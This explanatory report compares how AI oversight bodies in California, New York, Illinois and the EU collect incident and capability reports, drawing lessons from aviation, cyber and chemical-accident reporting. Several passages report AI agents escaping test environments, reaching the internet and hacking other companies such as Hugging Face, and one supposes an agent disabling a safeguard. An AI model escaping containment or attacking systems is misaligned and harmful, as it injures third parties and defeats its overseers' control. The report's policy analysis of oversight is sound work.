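# Choosing Metrics for AI Incident and Capability Reporting to Oversight Bodies

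## What developers report, and to whom

In AI incident and capability reporting, companies that build advanced AI models tell public bodies what has gone wrong with those models, what the models can do and what risks the companies see in them. Until recently, most of this reporting was voluntary. California made part of it compulsory from January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, Illinois enacted a similar one in July 2026, and the European Union's general AI law, the AI Act, has its own reporting requirements.

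An oversight body is a public agency or independent board that receives reports from developers and can act on them, investigate or publish. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each law sets a numerical threshold for who qualifies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties fall only on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York and Illinois use the same two figures.

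### Why public bodies depend on developers

A road-safety agency can buy a car and crash-test it, but an agency that wants to know about a frontier AI model has a harder time because most of what it needs is inside the company. This includes unreleased models, safety test results, and logs of recent activity by the company's own AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves).

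*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for closing that gap. It argues that policymakers who cannot see how companies design and use a technology cannot choose sensible aims for regulating it, let alone build an agency to do so. Its example is the EU AI Act, whose early drafts did not address foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. The paper contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators may inspect new aircraft technology, and with finance, where regulators get privileged access to new products. Public records did not close the gap either. By 2024 the AI Incident Database, set up by the non-profit Partnership on AI, held more than 2,000 reports, but they covered tangible harm from systems already in use and left out near misses and weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited.

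Kolt and colleagues also proposed that developers report details of training runs, computing power and data only to governments, since competitors could profit from them. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts, and developers that contribute information of their own. They concede that the boundary between these two categories is blurry. For example, a new technique for making a model behave as its makers intend is a safeguard, but it also helps the company build a better product.

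They say a government body fit to receive such material must be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, have the staff and legal power to respond, and be independent. They call this a new "muscle" that governments will have to grow. They also say developers might hold back to protect trade secrets or their reputation, to avoid legal liability, or for fear that rivals will stay silent. They worry, too, that a company required to disclose its safety test results has a reason to run fewer or gentler tests, which bears directly on the choice of metrics.

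These are arguments about how to design reporting, and in 2024 there was little practice to test them against. Three of the ten authors, including Kolt, did the work at Google DeepMind, a company that such duties would cover. The premise that governments see too little is more believable when people inside a developer concede it. Their affiliation is also a reason to examine more closely the remedies that would suit developers, such as legal protection for companies that report.

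### The basic terms

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent's hacking skill inside a computer network meant to be isolated, but one machine still has an internet connection by mistake. That connection is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. If the agent escapes through it and an engineer stops it before it touches anyone else's system, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the agent breaks into another company's server, that is an incident, an event in which an AI system caused harm. Some definitions of "incident" also include near misses, so two accurate counts for the same year can differ widely.

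The agent's skill at breaking in is a capability, something the model can do whether or not it has done it outside a test. A metric is a quantity together with the procedure for obtaining it. The share of 100 set hacking tasks that the agent completes is a capability metric, and the number of escapes in a quarter is an incident metric. Neither can replace the other, because a more skilled model in a better-sealed network may well score higher and escape less often.

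Comparing counts also requires knowing the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which incidents could occur, such as miles driven or hours of agent work. Six escapes in 200,000 agent-hours is ten times the rate of six escapes in two million. Self-reported data is data that the overseen party produces and submits itself. In the example, nearly all the data is self-reported, because the developer runs the agent, keeps the logs, writes the test and is usually the only one in a position to notice the escape.

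### Reporting, sharing and response

People often use "incident reporting" for three different activities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is the clearest attempt to separate them. The Forum is an industry association whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In the case of the agent that broke into a server, incident response is the real-time work of the developer's engineers, who cut the agent off, trace what it did and repair the damage, perhaps with outside help. Incident reporting comes afterwards, when the developer sends a formal notice to a public authority because the event meets a legal definition. Reporting goes one way, from developer to authority, and its purpose is to let the authority know what is happening in the industry. Information sharing includes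 the developer's researchers telling their counterparts elsewhere, some weeks later, which safeguard failed, so that others can check their own. It is continuous, runs in many directions and depends on trust.

The Forum argues that a rule made for one of these activities can damage another. If describing a weakness to its peers obliges a company to file a formal report, it will describe fewer weaknesses. A deadline that requires a finished analysis of causes will produce hasty and unreliable reports. A duty to report also does not provide staff to act on the reports. California law separates some of these activities. When an incident threatens death or serious injury, the developer must quickly notify whichever police or public safety agency can deal with it, while the ordinary report goes to a different recipient on a longer deadline.

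The Forum's case is weaker on near misses. It holds that voluntary sharing generally suits them better than formal reports, because broad triggers (the conditions that make a report compulsory) would bury serious cases under trivial ones. Too many reports is a real danger, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file them, and its own sharing channel does little for an oversight body. The agreement its members signed in March 2025 has so far operated among the member firms, and the Forum still describes sharing with governments as a plan. In slides presented two days after the brief, at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, the Forum added that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. A near miss shared only through this channel reaches a developer's rivals but no public authority. Kolt and colleagues, by contrast, say governments should receive reports of near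 misses.

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments, reached the open internet and carried out cyberattacks on other websites and companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). California's SB 53 mostly limits the reporting duty to events that involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, so what people would ordinarily call an incident is often not a "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the duty to loss-of-control events like these.

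### Who receives the reports

In California, developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. Its page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal that accepts reports of critical safety incidents, which members of the public may also file, and periodic summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Internal use means a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, within the company.

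The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) put New York's RAISE Act into its final form. Under the act, developers report to DIGIT, an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT has already opened its portal, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and its guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Unlike California's agency, DIGIT may write rules that require further kinds of report.

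Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Lawyers disagree about when that duty begins. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives January 2027 as the law's effective date and January 2028 as the start of the framework and audit duties, whereas the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* puts incident reporting in January 2028 as well.

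In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Providers of models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk report serious incidents to the office. The Act defines a serious incident by a list of harms.

| Recipient | Incident reports | Regular or standing reports | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery | Internal-use risk summaries, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | January 2026 |
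| New York Department of Financial Services (DIGIT) | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Internal-use risk summaries, quarterly; statement of ownership and contacts, every two years | January 2027 |
| Illinois emergency management agency, with the Attorney General | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Internal-use risk summaries, every three months (to the agency); statement of ownership and contacts, yearly; audit report, yearly | January 2027 for the ownership statement; audits from January 2028 |
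| EU AI Office | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Technical documentation, on request | August 2025 |

The state agencies keep most of this confidential. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests in all three states, and the public will get anonymised totals instead, starting in California in 2027 and in New York in 2028. Large developers must publish a framework on their own websites explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. Oversight bodies get most capability metrics from these public documents.

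### What a number is for

This system requires few measurements. A California incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. SB 53 does not require a count of similar events, the exposure over which they occurred, or any test score, and it lets the developer decide what goes in the internal-use summary. Someone will have to decide which numbers to add. Listing everything measurable would be a poor choice, because a metric is good only for a particular decision by a particular body.

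SB 53 gives two California agencies tasks that require different information. The Office of Emergency Services may pass an incident report on to the Governor, the federal government or another state agency. To choose well, it needs to know what happened, whether the danger continues and who can stop it. A yearly incident rate would hardly help. From 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature each year on whether the legal definition of a frontier model still captures the models at the frontier. For that, it needs comparable figures on training compute and capability across companies, and a single incident is nearly useless. The Legislature also told the department to favour definitions that people other than the developer can verify, which counts against any figure that only the developer can produce.

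According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the state's expert panel recommended in November 2026 that developers disclose a new figure, the amount of computing power they use to automate AI development. The panel also recommended that the state allow government limits on the use of AI to design AI. The two recommendations make sense together, since an official who may set a limit needs to know how much of the activity is going on. If legislators adopted only the disclosure, the state would receive the figure every year but would still have to work out which of its decisions the figure could change.

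## How a body's legal purpose decides what it should ask for

The law that created or empowered a body sets its statutory purpose. That purpose limits the decisions the body can make, and therefore the figures it can use. Most bodies that receive incident reports have one or more of five purposes.

| Purpose | Decision the report serves | Speed | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | Whom to warn, whom to send | Hours | A few facts, guesses allowed, with names |
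| Investigation | What caused the event | Days to secure evidence, months to finish | Everything, down to raw logs |
| Enforcement | Whether the developer broke a rule | Weeks or months | Narrow, provable facts that match the rule's wording |
| Learning | What warning to give others | Days if the hazard is live, otherwise months | A frank account of the mechanism; names unnecessary |
| Advice to lawmakers | Whether to change the law | Once a year | Totals that are comparable across companies and years |

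In the earlier example of the agent that gets out of its test network and into another company's server, an emergency office wants a list of the systems the agent has reached and the phone number of an engineer who can shut it off. The agent's score on a hacking test matters to the office only if it changes whom the office warns.

A body that investigates AI incidents, as the US Chemical Safety Board investigates chemical accidents, needs the logs, the exact model version, the agent's instructions and the network settings, most of which won't fit on a form. The first report only has to establish that something happened and who holds the evidence. Collecting the evidence itself depends on a legal power to investigate inside the company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists on its *Updates* page a July 2026 post on outside investigations of misbehaving agents. The post covers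 the questions these investigations should answer, the access they might need and how to share the findings.

Enforcement depends on how a rule is worded. If developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it occurred, the useful data are when staff first had that reason and when the report arrived. The evidence for both times must hold up in court.

A body that spreads lessons should also ask for near misses, since an escape that harmed nobody can expose the same weakness as one that did. It also needs reports to share a common vocabulary. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its incident form in November 2026. The form now asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and it uses the terms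 of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, to ask about the attacker's behaviour. CISA hopes to notice when incidents that look separate belong to one trend. California's AI form has only a short plain description, so two developers could describe the same failure so differently that nobody would connect their reports.

An adviser to lawmakers needs counts, the exposure behind them and definitions that stay the same from year to year, rather than a vivid case.

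One office can serve several of these purposes, but they conflict over whether a report should name the developer. Emergency staff and prosecutors need the name to do their work, while people tend to describe their own mistakes more freely when their names won't be attached to the account.

### California's emergency office

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES, hosts the portal for AI reports. It would be a sensible place to report an agent loose on the internet, if the report came quickly. SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a warning of imminent danger within 24 hours. However, that warning may go to a police force, leaving Cal OES with only the 15-day report.

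The office is also not well placed to investigate. It must review developers' reports and may review those from the public, but the section gives it no power to demand logs or question staff. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. The Attorney General is responsible for penalties.

Cal OES also has difficulty spreading lessons from incidents. When it passes an incident report to another public body, it must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The permitted recipients do not include other developers, who would have the most use for a warning about a failed safeguard.

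The remaining purpose of SB 53 is to advise lawmakers, and this may well be its main one. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, while public bodies check what companies claim. They list the triage of incident information among the design choices California makes at the start of implementation, and they expect the state will need to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The group was well placed to understand both government and industry, since one writer now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic.

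If SB 53 is meant to gather evidence for policy, its short form and narrow trigger serve that aim poorly. When the OpenAI agents that escaped in 2026 hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, the state concluded that the event fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), so the law missed some of the best evidence of the year.

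### California's annual summary

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report on critical safety incidents. The state's register of required reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists a due date every January until 2038. Each report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed since the previous report.

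The law bars disclosing anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that other federal or state law prohibits. Cal OES has to decide in each case what these exceptions cover. The total also includes only "reviewed" incidents, and the office need not review what members of the public send in, so an incident that only an outsider noticed could be left out without anyone having judged it.

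It is hard to keep companies anonymous when so few train models above the threshold. If the summary lists two incidents, one of them from internal use, in a year when the press covered one company's internal accident at length, most readers would guess which company it was. Cal OES could make the figures vague enough to prevent this, but legislators would then learn little more than that incidents had occurred.

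Cal OES could still publish some useful figures within these limits. The form gives the date of each incident, and the office knows when each report arrived, so it can publish the typical gap between the two without asking developers for anything new. A long gap means that developers discover incidents late or report them late, and either would interest a legislator considering the 15-day deadline. The office could also publish the number of reports in each legal category, the share linked to internal use, the number it passed to other agencies and the number of public reports it left unreviewed.

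The first summary could easily report no incidents. Given the threshold, that would mean only that no developer had reported an event involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. Any number of escapes could still have occurred. Cal OES can keep legislators from reading a zero as evidence of safety by adding a sentence on what the definition leaves out.

### New York's financial regulator

New York's office, DIGIT, can ask for more than California's because it can write rules. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), those rules may require information from after a critical safety incident. With such a rule, DIGIT could require a developer to report an incident's cause once the developer has found it, which California's office cannot do. DIGIT may also share reports with other agencies, including the state Attorney General. Its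 yearly summary has much the same limits as California's, but must include any recommendations for changing the act. California's reporting section does not require recommendations from Cal OES.

The law's reporting requirements reflect the placement of oversight inside the Department of Financial Services. A large developer must file a statement naming everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and a privately held one must cover the past five years. Bank supervisors routinely want to know who controls a firm. Ownership information helps a regulator serve legal papers, but it is nearly useless for responding when an agent escapes. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents also matches the one the department already applies to banks and insurers that suffer cyberattacks.

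A supervisor can make best use of the quarterly internal-use summaries, because someone who reads the same company's summary four times a year can notice that a risk assessment has changed and ask why. The office is least suited to handling emergencies. New York, like California, separately requires developers to notify police or public safety agencies within 24 hours when there is imminent danger, but they must still report to DIGIT.

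The law emphasizes enforcement. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and violations include failing to report an incident and failing to follow one's own published safety framework. An honest account of an incident may therefore be evidence that the developer broke its framework. A company lawyer who sees this will still file the report, because not filing is also a violation, but will keep the description short. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives the report from the start.

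### The 2024 federal proposal

A mismatch between a body's purpose and its questions can also put the whole reporting duty in doubt. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, proposed requiring AI developers to report regularly. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President make sure that American industry can supply the national defence and authorises the government to collect information for studies of industrial capacity.

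The proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2024), covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough internal networking. A cluster of that size running at its peak would complete a 10^26-operation training run in under 12 days. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded these thresholds.

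Each company would have sent an email every quarter listing what it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, with 14 days to fix an incomplete filing and seven to clarify an answer. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm as much for seven more quarters. The questions had to cover four topics:

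- training activities, planned or under way, and how the company protects them from attack;
- who owns and holds the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company guards them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company did in response;
- anything else about safety, reliability or national security risk.

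BIS was particularly interested in red-team results on four dangers: helping non-state actors get biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The objection is that these last questions have little to do with industrial capacity. BIS says most of its surveys cover employment, supply chains, finances, production, research spending, competition and export controls, with a few non-standard questions at times. A bureau that measures whether the country can make enough of something might fairly ask how many companies train large models and how much computing power they use. Whether a model would help someone make a pathogen is a question for a safety regulator, and Congress had not given BIS that role.

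BIS replied in the proposal that defence manufacturers were already putting AI into aircraft, sensors and security software. It argued that the government could not count on models that might fail unpredictably or that an enemy could disable, so it needed to know how developers had tested them. BIS added that the government also had to prepare the defence industry for enemies who would use the models as weapons, and that dangerous-capability results would help it judge whether to invest in countermeasures. The statute's wording helps BIS's case. The act lets the President obtain information "necessary or appropriate" to administering it, and this power "includes" industry studies, so it is not limited to them. The act's definition of national defence also covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

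The reply is good on reliability and security, because a buyer of military equipment has to know whether the parts work. It is less convincing on biological weapons. The government would need a conclusion about the threat to decide whether to fund countermeasures, but it is less clear why an industrial survey should collect each company's test results every quarter for that purpose. BIS weakened its case in its press release, which called the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". Ensuring that products meet standards is a regulator's job, and the proposal contained no standard for models to meet.

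The rule never got far enough for a court to settle the argument. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as unfinished as of November 2024. BIS had written it to carry out an executive order by President Biden, and President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. The Defense Production Act is still in force, so a later administration could try again, but it would face the same objection. SB 53 avoids the problem because the legislature wrote catastrophic risk into the law.

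### Why pilots report to NASA

The oldest worked example of separating learning from enforcement comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop after its crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance. Everyone aboard died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

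The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that it was the wrong body to receive the reports. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency judged that more information would come in if the space agency NASA handled the raw reports and guaranteed reporters' anonymity. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, began running its Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976.

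In aviation, each kind of report goes to a body with a matching purpose. A pilot who files a report with NASA fills in a strip with a name and contact details. Analysts first screen the report. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, in both cases with the names attached. They send urgent hazards to the FAA without names. After screening, NASA stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt, keeping no copy, and analysts remove other identifying details from the account.

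A federal regulation bars the FAA from using these reports to NASA in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still find the pilot at fault, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.

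NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million. It has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. The system had considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule and played a part in the origins of the collision-avoidance equipment that airliners carry. This account comes from NASA, which runs the programme and admits that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

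The system is much weaker as a source of numbers. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says that the agency does not verify or validate the reports, and according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, under 20% of them reach the database. A rising count might mean more danger or more willingness to report. These limits are acceptable if the purpose is to find hazards, because one good account of a confusing approach is enough to get it fixed. A lawmaker who wanted an accident rate would need another source.

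### Use limits in the cyber incident law

A use limit legally restricts what a body may do with reported information. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) relies on use limits to get frank reports from companies, and unlike the aviation system it makes those reports compulsory. Operators in sectors such as energy, health and finance will have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) puts the number of organisations covered at about 316,000.

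The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* limits how reports to CISA may be used. Federal agencies may use them only for listed purposes, such as finding threats and weaknesses, responding to specific dangers and prosecuting crimes that arise from the incident. No federal, state, local or tribal government may regulate or penalise the reporting company based on information obtained solely from a report to CISA, unless that government has chosen to accept CISA reports as a way of meeting its own reporting rules. Courts may not admit the report as evidence, though the company's ordinary records remain open to discovery. Regulators may still use the reports when they write new cybersecurity rules.

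CISA's task under the law matches these limits. It must review each report immediately to see whether the incident is part of a continuing threat and, if so, quickly send anonymised warnings and defensive advice to others who may be at risk. Under a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, CISA may also demand information from an organisation that it believes failed to report, and it can follow up with a subpoena. Poireault reports that some in the industry think this power already makes CISA an enforcement authority, despite the limits on the reports.

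CIRCIA's compulsory reporting has not yet begun. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still under review on 10 November. At that point, Mascellino reported, only federal civilian agencies had to report. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). CIRCIA is therefore a carefully drafted model of use limits, but it provides no evidence yet that such limits lead companies to write franker reports under a compulsory rule.

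### Reports without consequences

The case against use limits is that a report does little to hold a company to account if it can never be used against that company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favours more disclosure but addresses the worry about what some scholars call "transparency washing", in which companies disclose information for the sake of it and nothing else changes. It argues that transparency is a means to an end and needs outside checking before it produces accountability. It also supports sending reports of harm to existing regulators, who can already act on many of the risks that come to light. A strict bar on regulatory use would stop them from acting on those reports.

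The objection is stronger for AI than for the older systems. A hospital that reports a cyberattack is its victim, but a developer whose agent broke into somebody else's server is closer to being the cause, and the people harmed may reasonably want the report to count against the developer.

The second difference is that use limits in aviation and cybersecurity leave regulators other ways to learn what happened. The FAA can hear of a violation from a controller or another crew, and it is barred from using only what it gets from NASA. An AI oversight body usually has only the developer's account. Hugging Face was in a position to notice the intrusion into its own systems, but when an agent disables a safeguard inside the developer's company, no outsider is harmed who could complain. For such events, a bar on using the developer's report would come close to giving the developer immunity. The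 main exception is reports from the developer's own employees, which SB 53 also provides for, but these depend on an employee being willing to make one.

Kolt and colleagues, by contrast, worry that developers will withhold anything that might create liability. An oversight body that gets nearly all its information from the developer is very vulnerable to reports with little detail. Penalties for failing to report don't fix this, because a developer can avoid them by filing a vague report.

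The aviation rules protect reports of near misses but not of accidents, and AI rules could do the same. A critical safety incident would carry full legal consequences, while a developer would report a near miss to a body that cannot punish it and may not pass the report to one that can. The approach would transfer imperfectly, because NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but nobody can do that for one frontier developer among a dozen. The protection would have to come from the limits on how the report can be used. So far, the three states have attached legal consequences to critical safety incidents, but none of their laws gives developers a protected way to report near misses.

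## The US Chemical Safety Board's attempt to count accidents

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (the Chemical Safety Board) investigates the causes of chemical accidents. It cannot fine companies or set safety standards. In 1990 Congress told it to make companies report their accidents, and it issued a rule in 2020, under a court order. Early on, it tried to count the country's chemical accidents by combining other agencies' records, but it had to withdraw the result.

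### What Congress asked for

Congress created the Board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990. Congress was frustrated that existing agencies were not investigating major chemical disasters adequately, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026). It modeled the Board on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane and train crashes.

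By law, the Board must find the cause of any accidental chemical release that kills or seriously injures someone or does substantial property damage, and recommend ways to prevent more. The same law requires it to write a regulation making companies report the releases it has the power to investigate. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), not the Board, enforces the reporting requirement.

The law specifies which accidents companies must report but does not state what the reports are for. They could be used only to decide where to send investigators, or also to compile a national count. The Board's position on this has changed over time.

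### The 600K report

A lack of funds kept the Chemical Safety Board from opening until 1998. That February, the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised it to judge itself by results, such as fewer accidents, and to begin by establishing a baseline. The Board tried to establish one in *Commercial Chemical Incidents in the United States, 1987-1996* (1999), known as the 600K report.

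Staff merged five federal databases:

- the US Fire Administration's reports of fires;
- the Department of Transportation's records of hazardous materials incidents;
- the log of the National Response Center, a Coast Guard hotline for reporting spills;
- the EPA's emergency notifications;
- the information system of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety agency.

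Together these databases held 10.1 million incident reports. Staff kept a report if it named a company, gave at least part of an address, involved a hazardous chemical and concerned a commercial site or vehicle. They dropped transport incidents on water. This filtering left 874,000 reports. Staff then compared records within and between the databases to find duplicate reports of the same event, which brought the total down to 604,653, or about 60,000 a year.

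Removing duplicates cut the total by 31%, but staff could not do it reliably. The databases used different names and spellings for the same chemical, and many addresses were incomplete. Two records of one spill could both stay in the total if the agencies had spelled the chemical differently. The agencies also did not define "chemical" consistently.

Much of the detail was also missing. Excluding fuels, "Chemical Not Recorded" ranked second on the report's list of the chemicals most often involved, with 17,270 incidents, and "Unknown Material" ranked third, with 15,581. None of the databases recorded root causes, only a presumed first event, such as an equipment failure. This was usually the best guess of whoever filed the report before anyone had investigated, and about 29% of the reports didn't include one.

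The headline number also covered very different events. About 71% of the incidents had no reported consequences, while 9,705 killed or injured someone. The report counted 2,565 deaths over the ten years, but the databases did not record whether the chemical had caused them. A truck driver killed by the impact of a crash could count as a chemical death if the truck was carrying chemicals. Transport accounted for 43% of the incidents, although the law defines the accidents the Board is responsible for as releases from a stationary site.

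The Board disclosed most of these problems but drew strong conclusions anyway. It compared the yearly deaths to two Boeing 737s crashing with everyone aboard. It also said the number of incidents had stayed roughly constant for ten years, and asked whether federal chemical safety rules were working. The data could not answer that question, because the count can also stay constant when accidents fall and reporting becomes more diligent.

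The Board's chairman had submitted the report to a House panel in February 1999 without a vote of the full Board, which must approve all its reports. In December 2000 the members voted unanimously to withdraw it. The Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Restructures Accident Data Program, Withdraws '600K' Study* gives the reasons. An internal staff review found that the database included casualties from transport accidents where hazardous materials were present only by coincidence. Some of the worst accidents, a series of fatal refinery explosions from the late 1980s and early 1990s, were missing or incomplete.

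Irv Rosenthal, a Board member, blamed the data sources, which other agencies had built for purposes such as starting an emergency response. He still thought it "surely true" that chemical accidents happened too often, but the Board had no way to measure where accidents were concentrated or whether prevention was working.

Some of the figures became confused as others repeated them. In 2000 the GAO summarised the Board's statistics as about 2,300 injuries and more than 100 deaths a year, and warned that they had serious limitations. The total in the Board's report works out at about 257 deaths a year. The report also gives an average of 127 incidents a year with at least one death, so someone may have mistaken fatal incidents for deaths.

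### Two decades without a rule

*Chemical Release Reporting* (2009), a Chemical Safety Board notice asking for public comments, explained why the Board had no reporting rule. The Board had long argued that the only purpose of such a rule was to tell it about major accidents, and that it could already learn of most of them from the internet, the news and the National Response Center.

A staff member monitored these sources at all hours. To help decide whether to send a team, the Board scored each incident on deaths and injuries, which counted most, and on factors such as evacuations, property losses, public concern, the company's history and how much investigators might learn. By 2009 staff were logging more than 1,000 incidents a year, up from about 600 when the log began. The Board attributed the rise to more news services and better search engines, so anyone who used the log to track accident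 trends could have mistaken better detection for a two-thirds increase in chemical accidents.

The Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security recommended an accident reporting rule in 2004, as did the GAO in 2008. The GAO noted that the Board had sometimes used its log to indicate the scale of serious accidents, including in testimony to Congress. Auditors checked a subset of the entries and found five accidents, about 6% of the cases reviewed, with the wrong number of deaths. Seven more, about 4%, lacked injury data. The Board had no procedure for checking that staff had entered data correctly. After withdrawing the 600K report because its sources were unsuited to counting, the Board had used another unsuitable source to describe the problem to Congress.

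### The choice in 2009

In the 2009 notice the Board accepted that the law required a rule. It also moved closer to the GAO's view that reports could do more than alert investigators. It now expected a rule to help it and others "identify issues and trends". It set out four ways to write one:

- Companies would report every accident that the Board had power to investigate. The Board feared that this would be too broad and would duplicate other agencies' work.
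- Companies would report basic facts about accidents with serious consequences, such as a death, a hospital admission or a large evacuation. Several other federal agencies already had rules of this kind.
- The Board would go on finding accidents for itself and then send a compulsory questionnaire to some of the companies, covering the most serious accidents and a sample of the rest.
- Companies would report releases of listed chemicals above set amounts. The Board's own investigations counted against this, because small amounts and unlisted chemicals had caused serious accidents.

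The questionnaire came closest to a statistical design. Companies would have answered it after the emergency was over, when they knew which materials and what type of operation were involved. Sampling would also have kept the work manageable for a small agency, which at the time was telephoning companies and emergency responders about roughly 60 incidents a year. But the Board would have drawn its sample from accidents it already knew about, mostly through the news, so the questionnaire could have corrected errors in the log but not identified accidents missing from it.

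The notice drew 27 comments. The American Society of Safety Engineers, with 32,000 members, urged the Board not to add another reporting requirement, according to ISHN's *ASSE opposes proposal to require Chemical Safety Board to collect chemical incident* (2009). The society argued that the Board already got timely information, that several layers of reporting rules existed, and that reports would be due just when supervisors were trying to contain an emergency. The Board did not propose a rule for another ten years.

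### The court order and the 2020 rule

Air Alliance Houston, an environmental group, and others sued the Board. On 4 February 2019 a federal judge in Washington ordered the Board to issue a final rule within 12 months. The Board published its proposal that December, allowing 30 days for comments and noting a court deadline of 5 February 2020 (Chemical Safety Board, *The CSB Proposes Rule on Accidental Release Reporting*, 2019). About 43 parties commented. The final rule, *Accidental Release Reporting* (Chemical Safety Board, 2020), took effect on 23 March 2020 as Part 1604 of Title 40 of the federal regulations.

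A release must be reported if it causes a death, an injury or illness requiring inpatient hospitalization, or estimated property damage of at least $1 million on or off the site. The owner or operator has eight hours from the release to email or telephone the Board. A company that has reported to the National Response Center under the federal law on hazardous releases can instead send the Board its report number within 30 minutes of making that report.

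The company must give:

- its name and contact details, and those of the person reporting;
- the location and approximate time;
- a brief description, and whether there was a fire, explosion, death, serious injury or property damage;
- the chemicals involved, with their registry numbers;
- an estimate of the property damage;
- whether anyone ordered an evacuation.

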